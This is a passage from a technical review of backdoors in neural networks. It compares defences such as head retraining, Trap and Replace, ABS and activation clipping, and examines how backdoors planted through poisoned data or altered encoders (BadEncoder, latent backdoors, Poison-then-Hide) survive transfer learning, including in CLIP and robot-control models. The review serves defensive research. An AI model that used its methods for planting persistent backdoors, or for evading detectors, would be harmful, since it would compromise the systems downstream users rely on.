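Trap and Replace tries to prevent this entanglement while the network is learning from the poisoned data. It attaches a second output branch to the early layers and trains that branch to reconstruct the original image. The training loss is

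classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss

with λ = 10 in the main experiments. The reconstruction loss measures the difference between the original and the reconstructed image, and includes a smaller term that favours smooth pictures. To reconstruct an automobile with a trigger, the early layers have to preserve information about the automobile. They can't simply turn every triggered image into something that resembles an airplane. The later classification layers have no such constraint, so they can still learn the backdoor.

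After this training, the defender discards the reconstruction branch and replaces the last three layers as before. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately:

| Training and treatment | Invisible trigger | Watermark | SIG | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fresh last three layers | 99.99% | 51.87% | 26.96% | 45.81% |
| Reconstruction training, old last three layers | 99.96% | 99.81% | 97.24% | 92.46% |
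| Reconstruction training, fresh last three layers | 0.72% | 12.01% | 0.01% | 5.37% |

The figures are attack success rates. Reconstruction training alone left the backdoor working but made it depend on the last three layers. The low rates in the bottom row also rule out the alternative explanation that these triggers would fool any newly trained head. In the feature plots, triggered automobile images were now grouped with clean automobile images.

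How well the defense works depends heavily on where the defender splits the network. When Wang and colleagues treated only the fully connected layer as the head, replacing it left the ASR between 96.02% and 99.99% on four triggers, even with reconstruction training. Also replacing the last two convolutional layers lowered the ASR to between 0.74% and 12.66%. Replacing four convolutional layers gave similar protection but reduced clean accuracy from roughly 83% to 75%, because 2,500 images were too few to retrain so many layers well.

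In these networks, training a fresh fully connected layer was therefore not enough to remove the backdoor, and the last two convolutional layers helped keep it working. However, each split required a separate training run with the reconstruction branch attached at a different depth, so the comparison does not trace a single backdoor through one network.

Two studies that retrained only the last layer got results that are hard to reconcile. Both used CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and included an attack that blends a picture into the image. Linear probing left an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in one study, but in the other the ASR was still 97.41% after the last layer was reinitialized and retrained. Reinitializing the layer should, if anything, have made the backdoor easier to remove.

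The WideResNet also passes only 64 features to its last layer, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18, which may leave less room to keep triggered images apart. The studies used different triggers, optimisers and learning rates, and Wang and colleagues trained with a reconstruction task. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the two experiments, so the 10% threshold applies only to the settings that Min and colleagues tested.

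As a defence, Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.95% to 4.75%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.54% to 82.93%. The method was about equally effective at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, but the study did not test the lower rates at which linear probing had failed completely. Its main limitation is that the defender has to train the network on the poisoned dataset, so the method cannot clean a downloaded network that has already been trained.

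Training can steer a backdoor into a part that the defender chooses. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shortcut branch that absorbs the backdoor during training and protects the main network. The method reduces the ASR to nearly zero in most cases, at poisoning rates as high as 50%. The branch captures the backdoor faster when more of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the method still suppresses BadNet and Blended, but with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

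### Networks without convolutional layers

If head retraining fails because of convolutional kernels, it should work in a network without them. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) compares the same retraining methods on malware classifiers with only fully connected layers. These classifiers take a list of a program's properties and label the program malicious or benign. The attacker wants malware with a trigger to be labeled benign. The paper treats the final layer as the head and all earlier layers as the trunk, and gives the defender clean data equal to 10% of the training set.

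On Android apps, the backdoor protected a single family of malware. These are the attack success rates at each poisoning rate:

| Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.91% | 99.90% | 99.45% | 99.72% |
| Last layer only | 98.69% | 99.90% | 98.86% | 100% |
| Trunk only, under a frozen random head | 70.38% | 97.07% | 0.03% | 56.09% |
| FST | 81.12% | 98.76% | 0.01% | 1.90% |

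Retraining the last layer failed at every rate, but changing the earlier layers sometimes removed almost the entire effect. This difference appeared in a network without convolutional kernels. Both this network and convolutional ones use earlier layers to transform the input before a small final layer classifies it. The experiment therefore supports a role for the earlier layers but gives no reason to single out convolution.

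The methods that changed the trunk were unreliable, though. Retraining it under a random head almost eliminated the backdoor at a 2% poisoning rate but left more than half of it at 5%. FST worked at both rates but failed at the lower two. With clean data equal to only 1% of the training set, FST left the ASR at 100% even at a 5% poisoning rate.

On Nguyen and colleagues' second dataset, which consists of Windows programs, all of these methods left an ASR above 99%. This result is weaker evidence about where a backdoor sits, because the trigger already fooled a clean classifier 70.19% of the time, compared with 0.01% on the Android data. The attacker had built the Windows trigger from properties that the classifier normally treats as signs of a benign program, so clean training is likely to preserve much of the response to it, as in the shared-channel case.

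*PBP* proposes a defence of the same name that looks for neurons that help reproduce the backdoored network's internal activity. It then alternates ordinary training steps with steps that reverse the updates to those neurons. The defence reduced the ASR to between 0.89% and 13.26% on the Android data and to between 15.44% and 17.83% on the Windows data, but it also lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 3 points.

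Nguyen and colleagues also repeated FST on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, it left an ASR below 2% for BadNet and SIG at every poisoning rate, and between 1.56% and 11.19% for Blended. With VGG19-BN, which has several layers in its head, the ASR for Blended was between 23.99% and 29.10%. The ResNet-18 results broadly confirm those from 2023, but the VGG19-BN results differ more from the earlier ones, in which Min and colleagues reported an average ASR of 6.18% over all their attacks.

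### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies usually train only a small part of a large pre-trained network. They are therefore relevant to head retraining, but they do not repeat the 2023 comparison.

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with an unpoisoned image encoder as the trunk and trained mainly the classification layers on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. The resulting classifiers had ASRs of 92.21% for BadNet and 89.12% for Blended. Training that barely changes the trunk can thus create a strong backdoor, as long as the trunk's existing features respond to the trigger.

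In the same study, when only the head was trained, poisoned examples blended in with clean ones in feature space, which made them hard to detect, even though the trunk had not learned the attack. Overlap between triggered and clean images in a feature plot is therefore weak evidence of a backdoored trunk unless the triggered images have moved toward the *target* class. The plots in *Trap and Replace* show this difference. Triggered automobiles lay among airplanes when the early layers had learned the backdoor, and among automobiles when they had not.

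*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tests a much larger model, CLIP, which matches images with text. The attack ties the trigger to features that the model also uses for ordinary images. The user then freezes CLIP's main network and trains only a small adaptation module on sixteen clean images per ImageNet class. The backdoor remains about as effective as BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP. Retraining a small module therefore fails on this larger model too, but against an attack that deliberately exploits the features clean training needs.

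In the same paper's measurements on ImageNet classifiers, the channels involved in conventional backdoors contribute very little when the input is clean, which resembles the dedicated-channel case. The new attack is closer to the shared-channel case, since its channels contribute about as much as ordinary ones on clean inputs.

These later results agree with the 2023 finding that retraining a small final part of the network on clean data can leave a backdoor intact. The later experiments did not test whether the same retraining becomes effective at poisoning rates of 10% and above, so only the original experiments support that part of the finding. The conflicting result from *Trap and Replace* remains unexplained.

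## New heads for new tasks: what survives transfer learning

When an attacker has altered a network's trunk, transfer learning puts a fresh head on it, which most experiments on the original task don't do. The new task has different classes, so at least the output layer has to start from random weights.

### From American to Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with Faster R-CNN, a detector that picks out regions of a photograph and classifies each one. It has five convolutional layers in its trunk and three fully connected layers in its head. They first trained it on poisoned data to sort American signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The transfer test appears to have used their "random target" backdoor, in which a yellow square leads to a random wrong label. That network correctly classified 86.4% of clean American signs but only 1.3% of those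 with the yellow square.

They then played the part of an unsuspecting user. They kept the convolutional layers, widened the output layer to five classes, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with an honestly trained American network. The backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. The honest network managed 72.7% and 70.2%. The table gives the points of accuracy that each network lost when the trigger was present:

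| Type of sign | Backdoored trunk | Honest trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| Mandatory | 22.3 | 4.8 |
| Other | 17.2 | 2.4 |
| Information | 11.6 | none (2.4 gained) |
| Prohibitory | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Average | 13.3 | 2.5 |

On average, the backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13.3 points lost. The share varies by type of sign. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points, but the clean network lost 17.3 from the sticker alone. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost almost as much, 22.3 points, while the clean network lost only 4.8.

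The trunk's response to the yellow square therefore survived the transfer, and the new head was sensitive to it. Gu and colleagues also found that the same units in the last convolutional layer still responded to the trigger. (The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which they amplified those units.)

The experiment does not show that a *targeted* backdoor survives. Gu and colleagues set no target class and counted any loss of accuracy as success, and the new network still classified most triggered signs correctly. Because the task and the head changed together, it is also unclear how much each contributed to weakening the backdoor.

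The gradient argument predicts this small, undirected loss for a dedicated trigger channel under a new head, since the head's weights for that channel are largely accidental. The random labels may also have contributed, because they did not train the trunk to make triggered signs resemble any particular class, so the signs had no familiar features for the new head to detect.

### A trigger that imitates another object

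*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* tests a backdoor that can still target a specific class after transfer learning. The attacker alters the convolutional layers of VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, so that a small patch produces roughly the same features as a picture the attacker chooses. A second network generates the patch from that picture. The attacker can therefore target a class added after the backdoor was planted, as long as they have a picture of that class.

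The researchers then trained a new classifier from scratch on clean photographs of five kinds of flower. It classified 91.56% of clean photographs correctly, against 91.70% for a classifier on an unaltered VGG16. With the patch added to the photographs, it classified 38.15% of them as the attacker's flower. The classifier on the unaltered network did so for only 3.14% and still classified 87.24% correctly.

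A success rate of 38.15% is modest, but the original network with its own head reached only 50.27% on ImageNet, where the target was one of 1,000 classes. The features of the target picture evidently carried over to a head trained without triggers.

### Encoders trained without labels

Many developers now start from a trunk, usually called an encoder, that somebody else trained on unlabelled images through self-supervised learning. A common method trains the encoder to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. The developer then adds a classifier and trains it on a smaller labelled dataset.

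In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered pretrained image encoders so that any image with a white square has nearly the same features as a "reference" picture from the target class, while other images keep roughly their old features. For each new task, they trained a classifier with two hidden layers from scratch on clean data, using features from an altered ResNet-18 encoder. The tasks included classifying photographs from STL10, which has ten classes, and house-number digits from SVHN.

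| Encoder trained on | New task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.30% | 98.51% |

The clean-encoder column shows that the trigger does not simply fool any network. Its SVHN figures are high because the target, the digit one, is also the most common class, and the ASR here includes images that really belong to the target class. Classifiers built on the backdoored encoder mostly had clean accuracy within one point of those built on the clean encoder. A single encoder could also carry three triggers for three different tasks, with success rates between 93.35% and 100%.

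Jia and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which can classify images without a trained head. It compares an image's features with those of sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and picks the closest match. The attack changed only the image encoder, but on STL10 the trigger produced the target class 99.96% of the time, against 10.08% with the original encoder. Clean accuracy fell from 94.60% to 92.80%. This classifier had no head that could have stored a link between trigger and target.

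The head still matters because it determines which class the imitated features belong to. Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on STL10 with three reference pictures of trucks. The first gave an ASR of 99.73%, the second 11.64% and the third 0.23%. The new classifier had classified the first picture correctly as a truck but misclassified the other two.

About a tenth of the test images show trucks, so a trigger with no effect would have scored around 10%, not 0.23%. The trigger must therefore have made the network misclassify nearly all the real trucks. The backdoor was still active, but it was sending images to another class, presumably the one the head had wrongly assigned to the reference picture.

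In *BadEncoder*, the attacker edits the encoder directly. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues gave the attacker much less control in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They pasted a patch onto half the images of one class in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which was about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They trained encoders on this poisoned data without labels, then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean, labelled images.

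They counted false positives, meaning images of other classes that the network assigned to the target. The validation set has 4,950 such images. With the trigger present, the averages over ten pairs of target and trigger were as follows:

| Training method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder, head trained on 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, head trained on 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 606 |
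| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 1,872 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 1,491 |

The clean-encoder figures are for heads trained on 1% of the labels, and those for 10% are similar. Heads trained with few labels on the poisoned encoders assigned between 9% and 29% of the images to the target, far below the rates in *BadEncoder*. Results varied widely by target, from 289 to 3,682 false positives for BYOL.

Training the head on ten times as many clean labels made the trigger more effective with all three methods. If the head had only lacked data, the extra labels should have weakened the trigger. The increase makes sense if triggered images share features with the target class, because a head that recognises the class better then also responds more strongly to the trigger. Saha and colleagues found the same overlap when they mapped the feature space. Triggered images lay close to the target class in the poisoned encoder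 but were scattered in the clean one.

On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, a trigger meant to make the model predict "Rottweiler" also caused many predictions of Dobermans, Staffordshire bull terriers and other dogs. The encoder had apparently associated the patch with dogs of a certain kind, and the head then divided the triggered images among those breeds.

Saha and colleagues removed most of the effect by training a new encoder to reproduce the poisoned encoder's similarities between clean images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, doing this with a quarter of the dataset cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, while clean accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. The linear classifier on top had the same kind of clean training before and after, so the drop in false positives came from replacing the encoder.

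### Latent backdoors

Yuanshun Yao and three co-workers studied a related attack in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019). A "teacher" network, for example one that recognises celebrities, carries a backdoor for a person who is not among its classes. The backdoor has no effect until a user builds a "student" network from the teacher and includes that person among its classes. To plant the backdoor, the attacker matches the features of triggered images to those of the target person's images at an intermediate layer, then restores the teacher's original output layer.

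In four tasks, the user froze the early layers and trained the rest on clean data:

| New task | Layers in the network | Frozen layers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | first 3 | 96.6% |
| US traffic signs | 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected | first 6 | 100% |
| Faces | 13 convolutional, 3 fully connected | first 14 | 100% |
| Irises | 13 convolutional, 3 fully connected | first 15 | 100% |

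The traffic-sign network was the only one whose frozen layers were all convolutional. In the other three, the frozen layers included one or two fully connected layers, so those results show that a backdoor survives retraining of the final layers but do not distinguish the role of the convolutional layers from that of the fully connected ones. Even in the traffic-sign network, the first fully connected layer was trained from the attacker's weights rather than from scratch, because a student model copies every layer but the last from its teacher before training the unfrozen ones (Yao, 2020, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*).

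The control has another problem. Yao's team first designed each trigger to make the unaltered teacher produce features like the target's, then changed the weights to strengthen the effect. Some of these triggers might therefore fool a student built on a clean teacher, but the main results give only the clean accuracy of such students, not their response to the trigger.

The team also varied how many layers the user trained. In the face network, the backdoor was at layer 14, the first fully connected layer. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers, but fell to 0% when the user also tuned any earlier layer. Clean accuracy fell as well, because the user had too few images to train so many layers.

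The attack worked best at the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one, and success dropped sharply at earlier layers. The researchers attributed the drop to the size of the earlier layers' output, which made the matching hard to compute. The drop therefore reflects a limit of their method and is weak evidence about where backdoors form in ordinary training.

### Which of these experiments isolate the trunk

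To show that the trunk alone is enough for a targeted backdoor, an experiment has to train the whole head from scratch on clean data, keep a target class, and test the same trigger on a clean trunk. The designs compare as follows:

| Study | Whole head new? | Target class? | Effect of the trigger | Effect with a clean trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | No | 13.3 points of accuracy lost | 2.5 points lost |
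| *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* | Yes | Yes | 38.15% to target | 3.14% |
| Jia and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Yes | Yes | 95.04–99.73% to target | 1.67–46.11% |
| Saha and colleagues, 1% of labels | Yes | Yes | 9–29% to target | below 0.5% |
| *Regula Sub-rosa*, traffic signs | Last layer only | Yes | 100% to target | Not given |

Three of the studies meet all the conditions, and together they show that a trunk can carry a targeted backdoor that works under a head the attacker did not train or modify.

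These three results show that the trunk alone can hold a backdoor, but not that ordinary backdoors usually sit there, because each attack could only place the backdoor in the trunk. The attacker in the VGG16 study kept the fully connected layers fixed and changed only the convolutional ones. Jia and colleagues altered an encoder that had no classifier attached, and Saha and colleagues poisoned training that used no class labels. Of the five, only the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues began with ordinary poisoned training of the trunk and head together, and its backdoor lost most of its effect in the transfer.

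### When the user trains the trunk as well

Retraining the whole network usually weakens these backdoors much more than a new head does. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that basic backdoors can still do harm when the user retrains only the last fully connected layer, but that end-to-end fine-tuning almost eliminates them.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend on how it was planted and on the learning rate. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports on a German traffic-sign classifier that a user fine-tunes on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while one that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single epoch. In the VGG16 study, training the convolutional layers together with the new classifier raised clean accuracy to as much as 95.24%, but at the learning rate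 that gave the best accuracy, the trigger still worked 17% to 29% of the time. A higher rate removed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy, so a user who can't see the trigger's success rate has no reason to choose it.

Saha and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They fine-tuned the whole model, and false positives rose only from 13 to 82. They could not tell whether the fine-tuning or the different training method kept the increase small. Two older methods that do not compare altered versions of a picture also picked up almost no backdoor, even with a frozen encoder, so the training method may well be part of the reason.

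Fine-tuning all layers from their old weights on the original task often left a backdoor largely intact. Fine-tuning on a new task may weaken the backdoor more because the network starts with large errors, which produce large gradients throughout the trunk.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on current pre-trained models while fine-tuning every layer. The models included ResNet-50 and two large image models built from attention layers, CLIP and DINOv2. In one test, the attacker chose "parking lot" as the target and prepared the model with one collection of aerial photographs, and the user fine-tuned it on another. The flip rate below is the share of non-target images that the network assigned to the target only when the trigger was present.

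| Attack | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.87% |
| Hibernated backdoor | 12.33% | 0.02% | 3.38% |
| Finetuning-activated backdoor | 17.93% | 0.27% | 5.29% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.46% | 48.91% | 39.74% |

The older attacks did better on a medical task with only two classes, where two of them had flip rates of about 60% on ResNet-50. The new attack trains the model on the expected task and the backdoor together. Jin and colleagues found that the better the model learned the ordinary task during this training, the more of the backdoor tended to survive. They suggest that the backdoor then relies on features the user's own training needs, which would make it a case of the shared channel.

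However, the backdoor does not always survive transfer. When the attacker prepared for house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate dropped from 45.22% to 0.04%, even though both tasks have the same ten classes.

Jin and colleagues optimised their trigger to fool a set of simulated fine-tuned models before they planted the backdoor. Three other triggers worked well at first but lost most of their effect in fine-tuning. Some of the attack's high success may therefore come from a trigger that fools fine-tuned models in general, even without a backdoor. Testing the trigger on a clean encoder fine-tuned in the same way would show how much, but the main comparison lacks this control.

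Larger systems reuse image encoders in the same way. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker alters only the image encoder, without knowing which language model the user will attach.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attacker first measures which modules' weights barely change during fine-tuning, whatever kind of layer they contain, and plants the backdoor only in those modules. After users had fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoor still succeeded 95.3% of the time on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack that did not select modules this way.

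## Measurements of how a trigger outweighs the object

When a stop sign has a yellow square stuck on it, the red octagon is still visible and the trunk can still respond to it. One explanation for the wrong answer is that the trigger causes activations large enough to outweigh the response to the real object. In the dog-and-cat example, the trigger channel reached 10 and the dog channel only 4. Researchers can test this explanation by measuring, raising and capping the activations.

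### Units that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for the trigger's effect inside both of their networks. In the digit classifier, the trigger was a bright pixel or small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the dataset's ordinary images. When they displayed the first layer's kernels as pictures, some appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

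Gu and colleagues found no such kernels in the traffic-sign network. They suggested that this network builds up its detector over several layers because signs in photographs, and the stickers on them, vary in size and angle. In the network's last convolutional layer, three groups of units were active only when the yellow square was present. The square did not change the average activations of the other units.

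These units could still have been a by-product with no effect on later layers. To test this, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the units by a factor k, then repeated the transfer to Swedish signs with a new head for each value of k.

| Factor k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
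| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

This is causal evidence because the experimenters scaled the units themselves and kept the rest of the trunk, the training images and the test images the same for every k. Accuracy on triggered signs fell with every increase in k, whereas scaling would have made no difference if the new head had ignored these units. Chance differences between training runs would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

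The result also fits the gradient argument. Training on clean signs doesn't change the new head's random weights for a unit they don't activate, so the trigger's effect on the class scores grows with that unit's activation. In the earlier calculation, an activation of 10 shifted the difference between two class scores by at most 0.9. Multiplying the activation by 20 raises that maximum to about 18, far more than the correct class's lead of 4.

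The fall in clean accuracy complicates this account, because scaling units that are inactive on clean signs should not affect those signs. The units may respond weakly to some Swedish signs. The scaling may also have activated some of them, since a unit that a negative constant had kept at zero can become active when its inputs are weighted twenty times as heavily. The experiment did not apply the same scaling to other units as a control. It also tested only the retrained Swedish network, so it does not show how much the American network's own backdoor depended on these units.

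An attacker can build a backdoor on this principle without any poisoned data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) starts with neurons that contribute little to an ordinary network's output. The attacker amplifies them so that they activate only on the trigger, and connects them to the output. This shows that a strong added signal is enough for a backdoor, but not that ordinary poisoning works the same way.

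### Peaks in activation maps

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, compared a clean and a backdoored AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on German traffic signs, using a small square as the trigger. They applied Grad-CAM, which weights the final convolutional layer's channels by their influence on a chosen class score and displays the result as a heat map over the image. In the backdoored network, the heat map for the target class lay on the trigger. In the clean network, adding the trigger barely changed the heat maps.

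They then summarised the final layer's activations in three ways: the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm) and the largest value (the ℓ∞ norm). The trigger raised all three, and the ℓ∞ norm the most. This suggests that the trigger produces a few high peaks rather than a general rise, as one would expect from a patch that covers only a small part of the image.

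However, the peaks accounted for only part of the backdoor. Removing the units with the highest peaks reduced the ASR only from 81.61% to 48.42%. The study also covers just one network and one kind of trigger.

### Stimulating one unit at a time

A defender can check a network for a backdoor without the trigger by setting a unit's activation directly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) do this in *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation). According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the procedure runs a clean image through the network, varies one unit's activation while holding all the others at their usual values, and records the score of every class. If some range of activations sharply raises the score of one class, ABS flags the unit as suspicious.

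A normal unit that recognises cats can also raise the "cat" score, so ABS needs a second step to distinguish it from a compromised one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that ABS searches for a small input pattern that strongly activates the suspect unit while changing the other units in its layer as little as possible. If this pattern works as a trigger, ABS flags the unit as compromised.

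Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most of their tests, using one clean image per class. In those networks, then, a high activation in one neuron was often enough to produce the target class whatever else was in the image. But ABS assumes that one neuron, or a small group of neurons, dominates the backdoor, which is not always true. *FaceHack* (2020) used smiles, raised eyebrows and other facial features as triggers, and found that they produced peaks in several neurons of the second-to-last layer.

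In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, ABS identified 96.7% of networks with a patch backdoor when the attacker had poisoned images of every class except the target, and 46.7% when only one class had been poisoned. For a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, the figures in the same two cases were 66.7% and 26.7%.

### How much the trigger has to add

That comparison comes from *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), which also explains why a trigger should be able to override an object. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, whereas real objects vary, as birds do in species and pose. This repetition makes the trigger easy to learn, and the network overfits to it.

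For a linear classifier, they derive a minimum size for the effect. Suppose that training has made the network classify every training image correctly, with the right class at least τ points ahead of every other. For a clean image x of class s, this gives

score_s(x) − score_t(x) ≥ τ

If the attacker adds a trigger v and labels the image as class t, training must also achieve

score_t(x + v) − score_s(x + v) ≥ τ

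Adding the two lines cancels everything that depends on x, and leaves

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger must therefore shift the scores by at least twice the minimum lead to cancel the object's lead and give the target an equal one. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) obtain the same bound for deep networks, but only as an approximation for small added patterns. A patch that replaces pixels can change the input too much for the approximation to hold.

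The bound applies to the total effect on the scores, not to any single activation. Suppose τ is 4, so the trigger has to contribute 8 points, and each feature's weight is 0.1 higher for the target class than for the true class. A trigger that acts through one feature must raise it by 80, an outsized activation, while one that acts through 400 features can outweigh the object by raising each by only 0.2.

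The *MM-BD* detector looks for a backdoor's effect on the class scores. For each class, it searches possible images for the one that gives that class the largest lead over the next-highest-scoring class. It reports a backdoor if one class's largest lead is abnormally large compared with those of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, it detected 76.7% to 100% of patch backdoors and 86.7% to 90% of chessboard backdoors, with false alarms on 13.3% of clean networks. The chessboard backdoor therefore usually produced an abnormal lead, even though its individual activations were close to normal.

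Wang and colleagues also illustrate the effect in a small example with three classes of points in a plane. The target class's maximum lead stood out more with 100 poisoned points than with 10. A larger lead should be harder to reverse, so this seems to conflict with the finding of Min and colleagues that retraining the last layer works best at high poisoning rates. The two results may still be compatible, since the maximum lead describes the most extreme image the search can find, not a typical image with the trigger.

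### Capping the activations

If a backdoor needs outsized activations, capping them should disable it. The *MM-BD* paper tests this with activation clipping, which replaces each activation a with

min(a, z)

where z is an upper limit. All positions in a channel share one limit. The defender chooses the limits by minimising

average squared change in the clean images' scores + λ × total size of the limits

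The method automatically adjusts λ to make the limits as low as possible while the network still classifies at least 95% of the defender's clean images correctly. It leaves all weights unchanged.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues applied limits to the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers, using 20 clean images per class. For a patch trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.9% to 1.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%. For a trigger that brightened a single pixel, the ASR fell from 91.3% to 9.0%. For a chessboard trigger, which brightens every other pixel by only 3 steps out of 255, the ASR barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.5%. With 500 images per class, the chessboard's ASR was still 53.1%.

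To find out why, Wang and colleagues calculated two sets of limits for the first layer, one just high enough for the network to classify clean images and the other just high enough for the trigger to work. With the patch, some channels needed much higher limits for the trigger than for clean images, while the two sets were much closer with the chessboard. They concluded that the chessboard probably acts through moderate changes in many neurons, as in the example with 400 features.

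These results show that the patch backdoor depended on unusually strong signals in convolutional layers near the input. They leave open where the network links those signals to the target class, because capping a signal in an early layer also keeps it from reaching later layers, where the link could be.

*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) changed the rule for choosing the limits so that it penalises large leads for any class rather than high limits. The table compares the two rules on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class. "True-class accuracy" is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their real class.

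| Trigger | ASR, no clipping | ASR, first rule | ASR, new rule | True-class accuracy, no clipping | True-class accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.57% | 83.57% |
| Faint blended patch | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 4.67% | 85.18% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 3.48% | 84.20% |
| Input-specific | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 5.50% | 81.86% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 5.72% | 85.76% |
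| Chessboard | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.59% | 52.12% |

The new rule lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. It helped most against the chessboard, but the results varied between networks with a standard deviation of 36 points. *PAD-FT* (2024) later used clipping for defenders who have no separate clean images. It first selects training images that are probably clean.

### Adding a signal or suppressing the object's

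A trigger could override an object in three ways. It could add evidence for the target class, as in the dog-and-cat example. It could leave the object's features intact but lower the true class's score through negative weights in the head. Or it could weaken the trunk's response to the object. Only the last removes information about the object from the features the head receives.

In most of these attacks, the recovery of true-class accuracy shown in the table is evidence against such a loss. Clipping cannot restore lost information, because it only lowers activations and does not retrain any weights. After clipping, the network again recognised 83.57% of the objects in images with the patch trigger, compared with about 88% in clean images. The object's signal must therefore have survived up to the layers where clipping took effect. The trigger's large activations may still have suppressed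 that signal in later layers, because clipping would also have stopped that suppression.

*UNICORN* (2023) tests the later layers more directly, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. The researchers kept the units most involved in the backdoor at their triggered values and used 100 random clean images to alter the values of the other units. The ASR was still 95.32%. The altered values came from images without a trigger, so the trigger had presumably not suppressed the objects' signals in them, yet the backdoor units outweighed those signals.

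The traffic-sign measurements by Gu and colleagues support the same conclusion, because the units outside the three trigger groups kept their usual average activations. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) shows theoretically that, in a simplified two-class model, fully reversing the shift that the trigger causes in the activations restores accuracy on triggered images to its level on clean images of the same class.

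Some evidence suggests that backdoors also lower the scores of other classes. Wang and colleagues searched for the input that gave "deer" the highest score in a network with a one-pixel backdoor targeting that class. The other classes scored much lower on this input than on the corresponding input for a clean network. Negative weights in the head could produce this result even if the trunk responds normally to the object. The test used only one backdoored network and an artificial input, so it does not show how much this effect contributes on real triggered images.

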